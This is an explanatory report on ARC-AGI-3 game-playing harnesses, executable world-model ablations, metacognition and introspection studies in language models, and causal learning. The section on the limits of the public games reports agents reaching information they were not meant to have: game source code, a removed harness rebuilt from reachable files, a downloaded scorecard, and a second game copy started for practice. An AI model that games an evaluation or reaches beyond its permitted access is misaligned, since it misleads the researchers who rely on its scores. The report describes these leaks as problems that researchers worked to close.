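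The foundation's main evidence comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of a fourth game, but in another, the model scored 0% with and without it. So the model could read the grids well enough to win, but the harness's benefit did not reliably carry over to other games.

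Two games are a small sample, and the Duke harness is not a clear example of a test-specific design. Its central idea was to let the model search its own history with Python, which would be just as useful for debugging software. Fox, who worked on that harness, won December's paper prize for a system based on much the same idea. A harness can be general in design and still have settings tuned to the games its designers tried it on, so hidden games are a better test than inspecting the code.

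Retained reasoning and compaction count as general under Chollet's distinction, since they contain nothing about games and OpenAI had built them for its ordinary products. The foundation still left them out at first because they differ from company to company, outsiders can't read the reasoning they preserve, and it believes a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes. OpenAI replies that a test without these features measures the model in a configuration few people would use. Since September the foundation has reported scores with and without them.

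The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, whereas a model in the Standard harness is more like someone who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to reconstruct it from a notebook.

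With the adapter, Astra also comes close to the strictest test of generality, in which a frozen system faces problems its builders did not have in mind. The games were hidden, and the harness was not made for them. But the foundation cautions that the games are small and have fixed rules and goals, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

Even if the games are hidden, a model may also have practised on similar ones. The foundation believes models had such practice for its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct code linking numbers to colours in those puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A company could also generate imitation games, and a model that had played enough of them would need less general ability to score well on the hidden set.

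## ARC-AGI-3 games: does writing and checking an explicit model of the game help

Several of the harnesses that score near 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games have the language model write each game's rules as a computer program. This program, an executable world model, calculates what happens next given the current situation and a move. The agent can test the program against moves it has already made and try out plans in it without using up moves in the game. Experiments so far suggest that this usually helps, but that it is expensive and helps much less than using a better language model.

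### Errors in the early runs

One argument for writing a program comes from the early runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three recurring errors. Most often, the models noticed what a move did but didn't work out what it was for. In a painting game, Opus had seen by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Finally, they could win a level without understanding it. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character, then didn't recover on the next level, which required the real rule.

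Opus quickly became confident in a false theory, while GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including correct ones, but committed to none. Writing a program could help with both problems, because the model has to commit to a rule to write it and may discover that the rule is false by testing the program. However, some of the errors may have come from the official harness, which deleted the models' reasoning after every move.

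### One game through the loop

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, divide a game program into four functions. One works out the starting state from the opening grid. The others take a state s and calculate the next state after a move a, the grid that the player should see, and the outcome (a win, a loss or neither):

s′ = δ(s, a), grid = ρ(s), outcome = ω(s)

The state can include facts that the grid doesn't show. In an invented game, a corridor has a blue square in cell 1, a wall further along, and a yellow outline in cell 12.

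1. The agent presses a key and the square moves to cell 4. The agent writes the rule that this key moves the square three cells right.
2. It presses the key again. The program predicts cell 7, but the square stays in cell 4, next to the wall. The agent changes the rule to "slide right until something is in the way" and replays both moves. The program now gets both right.
3. The agent clicks a grey bar and the wall opens. It adds this rule, guesses that the square belongs in the outline, and searches the program for a way to get there. One key press is enough, and the level ends.
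4. On the next level, the search finds a plan of five moves, starting with a click on the bar. The harness makes one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. After the third move the wall closes, which the program did not predict, so the harness cancels the last two moves.
5. The agent adds a counter that closes the wall two moves after a click. It replays every move from both levels, finds no mismatch, and plans again.

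The screen doesn't show the counter, so two identical grids can lead to different outcomes. Replay can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, since "three cells right" fitted all the evidence after the first move.

Sometimes the evidence only narrows the possibilities. In one public game, a bar of 64 lit cells shrinks as the player uses up a hidden allowance of M moves. After n moves it shows 64(M − n)/M cells, rounded to a whole number. If the bar drops to 63 after one move, M could be anything from 43 to 127. If it then drops to 61 after the second move, M must be between 43 and 51, which is consistent with the true allowance of 50.

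### Rodionov's ablation

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an early system of this kind. It solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, but it combined several techniques, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. In July he published an ablation, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, with four versions of a simpler agent:

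- **Text:** the agent has to keep a written description of the game.
- **Program:** it also has to keep a game program and planning code, organised however it likes.
- **Simplified:** the harness also prompts it regularly to replace special cases with general rules.
- **Verified:** the program also has to follow a fixed layout, and the agent gets tools that replay every recorded attempt and check all 4,096 cells of each grid.

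All four versions could run Python, so even the text agent could write short scripts. Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games, with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows average scores.

| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
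| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The verified agent did best in every row. But requiring only a program lowered the score in three of the four rows, by almost 8 points in one. Writing a simulator takes effort that could go into playing, and a faulty simulator can mislead the agent that relies on it.

The choice of language model mattered much more than the additions to the agent. At extra-high effort, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added 32 points to the text agent's score, while the full set of additions, from text to verified, added 13 points with GPT-5.4 and only 2 with GPT-5.5. The smaller gain with GPT-5.5 looks like internalisation. The 100-point ceiling doesn't explain it, since the additions recovered 22% of the points GPT-5.4 was missing and 8% of those GPT-5.5 was missing. At high effort, however, the additions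 added 5.0 points with GPT-5.4 and 6.8 with GPT-5.5.

One bad run may account for much of this disagreement. In one game, the verified GPT-5.5 agent at extra-high effort got stuck and scored 4.76, while the text agent scored 90.56. If the verified agent had matched the text agent on that game, its total gain would have been 5.7 points, or 21% of the missing points, nearly the same share as with GPT-5.4. Luck may have affected other games too, so the table is weak evidence either way about internalisation.

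The evidence on cost is stronger. The verified agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text agent. Extra reasoning was a better use of the money. With GPT-5.5, the text agent at extra-high effort scored 7 points higher than the verified agent at high effort, at a third of the cost.

Verification may not account for all of the verified agent's lead, because that version also had ready-made templates and a fixed layout. Rodionov did not test verification without the simplification prompts.

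He later compared the text and verified agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an updated harness.

| Sol's effort | Text | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 92.34 | 98.97 |
| Maximum | 95.97 | 98.77 |

At maximum effort, the text agent completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline, so an agent this strong doesn't need to maintain a program to finish the public games. The verified agent used even fewer moves (7,758 compared with 10,111) but cost more than three times as much. It also gained most of the few points that the text agent had missed, which suggests that Sol had not fully internalised the technique.

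### When an accurate program doesn't help

Lehmann and colleagues studied which agent should write the program, and when. Their system, Tycho, has a player that chooses the moves and, in some versions, a separate builder that works on the program. Both are the same language model with different instructions. In the first study, they ran four versions once each on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The "moves predicted" column gives the share of tested moves for which the program got every cell it predicted right.

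| Version | Score | Moves predicted | Builder calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | – | – | $6,110 |
| Player writes the program | 85.36 | 13.9% | 0 | $7,660 |
| Player may call the builder | 88.49 | 16.2% | 147 | $6,510 |
| Harness calls the builder after errors | 83.07 | 88.1% | 1,192 | $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but it scored 5 points lower than leaving the choice to the player. One reason is that the accuracy measure counts details that don't matter. A program that always draws a move counter one cell too short gets every grid wrong, though its plans may still work. In one level, the agent's program left the counter out of its predictions, and its search still found a 13-move route to the goal.

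An accurate program can also encode the wrong goal. In one game, the builder repeatedly reported that its program reproduced every observed move of a gripper and some blocks. But the player had never won a level, so the record contained no example of a win. The agent guessed from pictures on the screen that it should arrange the blocks in a row, and later that it should dock them vertically. The program found ways to reach these arrangements, but none of them ended the level. After 314 moves and 13 calls to the builder, the agent had not completed any level.

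Even a correct program helps only if the player acts on it. In every version, at most 6% of the moves matched a plan from Tycho's search program. Under automatic repair, the program could run before only 52% of the moves, so the 88.1% figure covers only about half of them.

Automatic repair may also have lost points because it used up its allowance of calls to the language model in five games. With one run of 25 games, the difference between the two builder versions is uncertain. When Lehmann and colleagues recalculated the difference on random resamples of the games, the 95% interval ran from 7 points in favor of automatic repair to 16 points against it. The advantage of an optional builder over no program was more certain, with an interval of 4 to 16 points.

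Lehmann and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to judge when a program is worth building, which is a form of self-monitoring.

### When every version scores close to 100

In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models, three runs of each version and an updated harness. Every version averaged at least 98.68, even without a program, so the remaining differences were in moves and cost. The table gives the average number of moves for the 25 games, with the cost in brackets.

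| Language model | No program | Player writes it | Optional builder | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 ($26) | 6,623 ($35) | 6,531 ($91) | 6,516 ($164) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 ($49) | 6,763 ($62) | 6,449 ($161) | 6,277 ($335) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 ($142) | 8,092 ($146) | 8,247 ($134) | 7,050 ($460) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 ($164) | 7,234 ($158) | 7,177 ($160) | 6,791 ($449) |

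The human baseline is 17,135 moves, and the shortest known solution takes 5,499. Automatic repair, which had seemed a poor choice with Opus 4.8, now used the fewest moves with every model. Its programs also influenced play much more. With Astra, 79% of the moves matched a plan from the search program. The new harness probably helped, since it let the player commit to several moves at once and gave the search a larger budget. An accurate program seems to help once the player follows its plans.

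The two Claude models hardly used the program unless the harness required it. In twelve runs where using it was optional, they called the builder once, though they wrote some search code of their own. Their first three columns are therefore nearly repeats of the same experiment. The two GPT models used the program in every run where it was available.

The cost of saving a move varied widely. Letting GPT-6.2 Sol write its own program saved 424 moves for an extra $9, or about 2 cents a move. Automatic repair with Opus 5.5 cost about 55 cents for each move saved. Paying 55 cents to save a move is poor value in a video game, but it would be cheap if each move took a day of laboratory work.

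### Removing one part of the loop

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the loop one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took humans the most moves.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check on each move during play | 52.4 |

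An agent with a program but no checks during play did worse than an agent with prose, which fits Rodionov's finding that adding a program alone lowered GPT-5.5's scores. Without the checks, an agent can keep following a plan after the game has stopped matching it, and such moves made up 58% of the total. In one level, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

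Search helped even when the program was accurate. At the start of another level, the program passed all 252 replay tests. Without search, the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 moves, compared with 65 for the full system.

Schema also beat ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, by 34 to 41 points on the full set of public games. Results from the other studies suggest that much of this gap comes from something other than the program, even though the coding agents can keep notes and run code. The last three rows of this table use Sol at maximum effort.

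| System | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 4.8 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary coding agent | 45.4 | 62.3 |
| Specialised harness, no program required | 79.1 (Tycho) | 96.0 (Rodionov) |
| Specialised harness with a program | 86.1 (Schema), 88.5 (Tycho) | 96.7 (Schema), 98.8 (Rodionov), 100 (Tycho) |

Rodionov's text agent also ran in Codex, but it scored 34 points more than Codex did in Zeng and colleagues' test. His harness prompted it to describe the game in writing and explain each failed attempt. Tycho's version without a program had a well-organised record of every move. Maintaining a program added only 1 to 9 points to the scores of these two agents. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different limits and prompts, but good record-keeping and prompting seem to provide most of the improvement.

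Lehmann and colleagues point out that Schema's developers got its earlier headline score of 98.98 by running Opus 4.8 on every game, using the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and keeping the better result. Rerunning only the low-scoring games this way raises the average even if the second run is no more skilled. For example, if a system scores either 50 or 100 on each game with equal probability, its true average is 75, but rerunning the games where it scored 50 and keeping the better score raises the average to 87.5. *Schema*, by Zeng and colleagues, reports the models separately, at 86.1 for Opus 4.8 and 99.2 for Fable 5.

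They also tested Schema on two benchmarks that appeared after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended in April 2026. One of them, DiG-bench, consists of text games with hidden rules and goals. With Schema, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at medium effort, up from 11, and all 21 at maximum effort, up from 19.

MazeBench is a world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. After 20,673 moves, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 in Codex, at a similar token cost. Astra learned early on that the player slides across ice until something stops it, and about 25,000 moves later it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through a room it had not seen. Engineers had to connect Schema to each benchmark, but the loop of writing, testing and planning stayed the same. This is better evidence of general usefulness than another high score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

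### Models that write their own shorthand

Stronger models may start to do some of this without a harness that requires it. GPT-6 Astra had no tools for running code in the official Standard harness, but its shorthand notes looked much like the state that a game program keeps. One line quoted by ARC Prize, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the player's direction. According to The Decoder, the earlier Claude Opus 5 also turned games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

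This is at most partial internalisation. No program runs such notes, so Astra has to work out the consequences of each move itself, and no outside tool compares its predictions with the record. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code but doesn't require it to write a program of the game. There, Astra built most of the loop itself. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added separate solvers for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. It had apparently learned the method, though it still used outside software to carry it out.

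### Limits of the public games

Most of this evidence comes from the same 25 games, and strong systems now complete nearly all of them. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes another program-writing harness, which scored 100 with Claude Opus 5. In its final runs with two language models, 48 of 50 game scores were perfect, leaving almost no room to measure improvement.

Kepler's score also counts only the moves in a final attempt, made after the agent had learned the game. The scored levels took 7,292 moves, but Wu's records of the whole effort contain at least 13,688. A system could look very efficient on this measure after a lot of practice. Rodionov instead gave each agent one continuous playthrough and counted its exploratory moves.

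Agents sometimes find information that they aren't meant to have. Wu had to discard a perfect run because the agent had access to the games' source code. He also tried to test agents without his harness, but they reconstructed it from files they could still reach. In an early version of Rodionov's system, one agent appears to have downloaded a published scorecard, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to practise in. Rodionov closed these routes before his ablation. He had noticed that simpler agents were more likely to use them, so such leaks can make an agent without a program look better than it is.

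Leaks through training data are harder to rule out. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and all four models in Tycho's second study came out after the games became public. A program that describes a game helps less if the model's training data already covered that game, so these experiments could underestimate how much a program helps in an unfamiliar game.

Rodionov's comparison would be more informative on the hidden games, but he had no access to them. The competition offers only indirect evidence about those games. Faisal notes that of the three winning entries, only the Duck, which won June's interim prize, had an agent that wrote code. But an agent can write code to play a game without maintaining a program that models the game's rules.

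The games also suit this method unusually well. The same move in the same state always has the same result, so a single clear mismatch proves that the program is wrong. Outside such games, a mismatch can have another cause. If a robot drops a cup, its rule for gripping may be wrong, or the handle may have been wet.

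## Metacognition: do these systems know what they know

Lehmann and colleagues found that playing the ARC-AGI-3 games well requires an agent to judge when a program of the game is worth building. Such judgements are part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

Monitoring and control can fail separately. A student who senses that she hasn't learned chapter four is monitoring, and if she rereads it, she is exercising control. But she might notice the gap and go to bed anyway, or reread every chapter on a fixed schedule without checking what she knows. Papers on language models use "metacognition" loosely, for anything from a confidence score to a comment on an earlier answer. For each finding, van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask what the model monitors, how the experimenters know, and whether the monitoring changes what the model does next.

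### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 50 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

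(4 × 15 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 24 points

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The five right and five wrong answers here form 25 pairs. Each right answer at 90% ranks above four wrong ones and ties with one, scoring 4.5. Each right answer at 70% ranks above two and ties with two, scoring 3. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 3 = 19.5, and 19.5/25 is 0.78. Random confidences would average 0.5.

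A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If the model had said 50% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these questions, with a discrimination of 0.5. A harness could remove the calibration error by replacing 90, 70 and 50 with 75, 50 and 0, but discrimination would stay at 0.78. An agent deciding what to check needs discrimination. If it has time to look up only six of the ten answers, checking those with the lowest confidence catches four of the five mistakes, while checking six at random catches three on average.

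Discrimination also depends on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a measure of discrimination, meta-d′, by a measure of task performance, d′. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answers. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes models' results on such measures as generally weak to moderate. It also cites evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making its self-assessment worse.

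### Training a model to predict its own mistakes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The models did better than chance. Training a small extra output to make this estimate from the model's internal activity worked better than training the model to write the estimate as a number.

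In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten small open models learn from this training, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training.

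Much of this improvement came from tracking consistency, which is how strongly a model favors one option. If the model gives M options the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model gives "Sydney" a 97% probability of being the capital of Australia, and Canberra and two other options 1% each, its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy, which Yax and colleagues define as the probability of the right option, is 0.01. On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99.

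On unfamiliar material, then, these models had mostly learned to tell whether their answer was settled. This helps spot guesses, but an agent that searches only when unsure would never check a settled but wrong answer about the capital of Australia. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones may do better. Still, a confidence score that works well on one subject may measure something different on another.

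### Bets and games instead of self-report

A model's training text contains many expressions of doubt, so the model can produce a plausible confidence level that doesn't reflect its internal state. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon recommends offering the model bets instead. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. If the model maximizes its expected score, its choice therefore shows whether it estimates p to be above or below 75%. Changing the penalty changes this threshold.

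zxsimon was on a team that won the executive-functions track of DeepMind's Kaggle contest for new cognitive tests. In the metacognition track, the entry *Prajna-Bench* (2026) gave seven models 100 items each, in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score, 0.58, and the open model Gemma-3-27B had the lowest, 0.30. These are the entrant's own results on a home-made scale, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

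Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use on animals. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. To maximize the team's score, the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman had identified these in an earlier test. He also controlled for cues to difficulty that anyone could use, such as the question's topic and length.

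After those controls, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its choice to answer was at most 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in its choices. Newer models tended to do better. When he replaced earlier success with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, a closer proxy for its internal confidence, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. But many models relied at least as much on cues about how hard the question was, which they often misread. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both of its members, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions.

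Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. He shows the model a question it has answered before, without its answer, tells it that the answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. To measure how often answers change anyway, he also ran a version in which he told the model that its answer had been lost in transmission. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the other strategies he tested, such as choosing a random or implausible answer, could explain the changes.

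### Looking for inside information

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first one's behavior from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seems to have had information that the records didn't supply. However, it needed special training to make these predictions, and Liu and colleagues note that such predictions become much harder on tasks unlike those in training.

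Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether they could detect the change. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this vector at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

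To succeed, the model had to report an injection before writing the injected word, and then name the concept. Otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions.

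In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector just before that point, Claude accepted the word as its own choice. Claude apparently relied partly on its earlier internal activity, which Lindsey had altered, to judge whether it had meant to say something.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, with no false reports in a few dozen trials without injections. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When the injection stopped before the reply began, correct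 naming fell sharply. The models could often detect that something had happened, but they seem to have named the right concept mainly because the injection made them more likely to mention it.

Detection is also fragile. At one setting that worked well, injection led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes even more often when asked whether it detected an injection, but at many other layers it said yes to that question no more often than to similar questions about another model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy at detecting injections from 75% to 38%, whereas such a document helped a smaller Qwen model.

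### An alarm or self-knowledge

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the best case for doubting that language models can introspect. For introspection in a strong sense, they require a model to use information that isn't available from its input and to represent something about its own state rather than merely react to it. A one-line program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would be accurate, but few people would call it self-aware.

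In some experiments, models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A re-examination of these experiments found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better, so the models hadn't needed access to their own internal states to make the predictions.

Singh and colleagues then added a condition to Lindsey's test. In some trials they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported these trials as injections too. When the prompt offered "manipulated by text" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. They conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything unusual, whatever its source. They make a similar objection to Binder and colleagues' result, because a model can predict its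 own answer by starting to work it out, without any representation of itself.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the most direct reply because it traces how detection works inside Gemma3-27B. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. This circuit is more elaborate than a general tendency to answer yes, and it is absent before post-training. In another model whose training stages are public, detection appeared only when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it to imitate good answers wasn't enough.

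Models may also detect more than they report. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7%. They think post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

This evidence shows that detection has an internal mechanism, but a general alarm could have the same mechanism. Singh and colleagues accept that models may be able to introspect, but say these experiments haven't shown it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that human introspection may be similar. In an influential 1977 account, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behavior. For general cognition, whether the alarm counts as introspection matters less than whether it goes off when a model is about to make an ordinary mistake, and injecting vectors doesn't test that.

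### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on what they know about themselves. It measured 16 models in eight subjects, then gave them tasks that each combined two subjects. It counted how often a model went ahead by itself in one of its weak subjects and got the answer wrong. Under ordinary instructions, this happened 60% of the time. Giving the models their own test scores made no significant difference. An outside program that used the scores to restrict what the model could do alone cut the rate to 14%.

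Some of that fall comes from the scoring. Handing a question to a tool or declining to answer never counts as a failure, so a program that always did one or the other would score perfectly without answering anything itself. *MIRROR* also reports a smaller drop elsewhere, from about 56% to 21%. The result for models that were shown their own scores is more revealing, because they had the information and didn't use it.

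The models were also too confident about combined tasks. In an expanded set, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of two independent parts right has only a 64% chance of getting both right. An agent that combines many steps or tools will be overconfident unless it accounts for this drop, even if it judges each step well.

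### When to use a tool

Researchers can measure whether an agent calls a tool at the right times. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone, and a search engine would correct 25 of its mistakes but make 5 of its right answers wrong. Searching every time gives a score of 80, searching on a random half of the questions gives 70 on average, and searching only where it helps gives 85. A score above 80 would therefore show that the agent is choosing well when to search, which can't be determined from the number of searches alone.

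In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models use a simulator if they chose. In games, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family still did slightly worse on average with access to it.

Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that gains nothing from a tool is right to ignore it. The researchers found more specific problems in what the models chose to simulate, how they interpreted the results, and whether they acted on them. Llama models called the simulator most often but gained little. Larger GPT models called it less than smaller ones, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. These models are now old, but uneven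 tool use has persisted. In Tycho's November 2026 experiments, the two Claude models rarely used a game program unless the harness required it.

### Learning when to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat planning as a purchase. If V is the reward an agent can expect from its situation c with a given plan, the benefit of making a new plan is

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

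The penalty for making a new plan combines the tokens needed to write it, the delay, and the instability from changing course too often. The agent should make a new plan only when A, the expected gain in reward, exceeds the total penalty. If a new plan would raise the expected reward from 4.0 to 4.6 and the penalty is 0.2, the plan is worth making. Two moves later, another plan might add only 0.1 and not be worth making.

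A 70-billion-weight Llama model first planned at fixed intervals in a maze-like graph and in Crafter, a simple survival game modelled on Minecraft. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. Planning before every move used more computation and did worse, partly because the agent kept abandoning its goals.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-weight model to decide for itself when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 recorded games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals. RL then rewarded it for progress in Crafter, with an optional penalty for the length of its plans. The network begins its output with either a plan or an action, so it needs no separate switch for planning. After training, it planned, followed the plan and replanned when necessary. It also learned faster than agents trained never to plan, and reached difficult goals more consistently. It could collect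 diamonds when given plans written by people, but not on its own.

All the RL comparisons were with agents that never planned, so they don't separate the value of planning from the value of choosing when to plan. They also don't show that the agent monitors its own thinking. It may have learned to plan when it reaches a dead end or is attacked, which only requires watching the game. The same doubt applies to *Search-G1*, which rewards a model according to whether it could have answered without searching. A model trained this way can learn when to search from cues in the question alone.

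A separate program can also help decide when a model should use a tool. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that reads a model's internal activity and improves these decisions. The model contained the relevant information but needed another program to act on it.

### Self-knowledge or a second opinion

Adding a probe or a critic may make the combined system better at catching mistakes without improving the model's knowledge of itself. In an extreme case, Yax and colleagues' training left the network unable to answer questions, so one version of the model answered and an altered version judged. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, so under their approach this could still count as metacognition. Researchers can run two further tests to check whether the added part has information from inside the model.

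One test, which follows Binder and colleagues' design, gives an outside model the same training and the same questions and answers as the added part, but no access to the answering model's activations. If the outside model predicts the mistakes equally well, the added part is giving a second opinion rather than monitoring the model. The other test changes the answering model. If further training makes it forget most of Roman history, a part that monitors the model should become less confident about questions on the Roman emperors, while a part that has only learned which questions are usually hard should not.

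An independent critic may be more useful than a model's assessment of its own answers, because the critic is less likely to share the model's misconceptions. But critics also reject right answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. A critic flags half of the 20 wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and the model revises everything flagged. If the revisions fix half of the flagged mistakes and spoil all the flagged right answers, the model gains 5 and loses 4, for a score of 81.

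The same critic would harm a better model. If the model gets 95 answers right, the critic leads it to fix about 1 mistake and make about 5 right answers wrong, so its score falls to roughly 91 or 92. GPT-4 had this problem in the graph-colouring experiment, where it rejected its own correct answers. An exact checker such as VAL doesn't reject valid plans if its description of the world is right, so it can remain useful as the model improves. Most questions outside planning, mathematics and code have no such checker.

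## Causal learning: can these systems find out what causes what

When no program can check an agent's belief, the agent can sometimes test it with an experiment, changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Experiments are also the most reliable way to learn what causes what.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose air pressure is low on a quarter of days, storms come on 80% of those days and never on others, and a barometer always reads the pressure correctly. A question about association is how likely a storm is when we see a low reading, and the answer is 80%. A question about intervention is how likely a storm is if someone forces the needle down, which Pearl writes as do(low reading). Forcing the needle breaks its link with the pressure, so the answer averages over all days:

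P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2

A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If a barometer's needle was low this morning and a storm came, would the storm still have come if the needle had been jammed at "fair"? Yes, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. A system that had learned only the association between low readings and storms could forecast storms well, but it might try to prevent one by moving the needle.

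### Which test settles the rule

Developmental psychologists study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Suppose there are two objects, A and B, and the machine needs both. Before any tests, a learner might consider four rules.

| Rule | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is enough | on | on | off |
| B is enough | on | off | on |
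| Either is enough | on | on | on |
| Both are needed | on | off | off |

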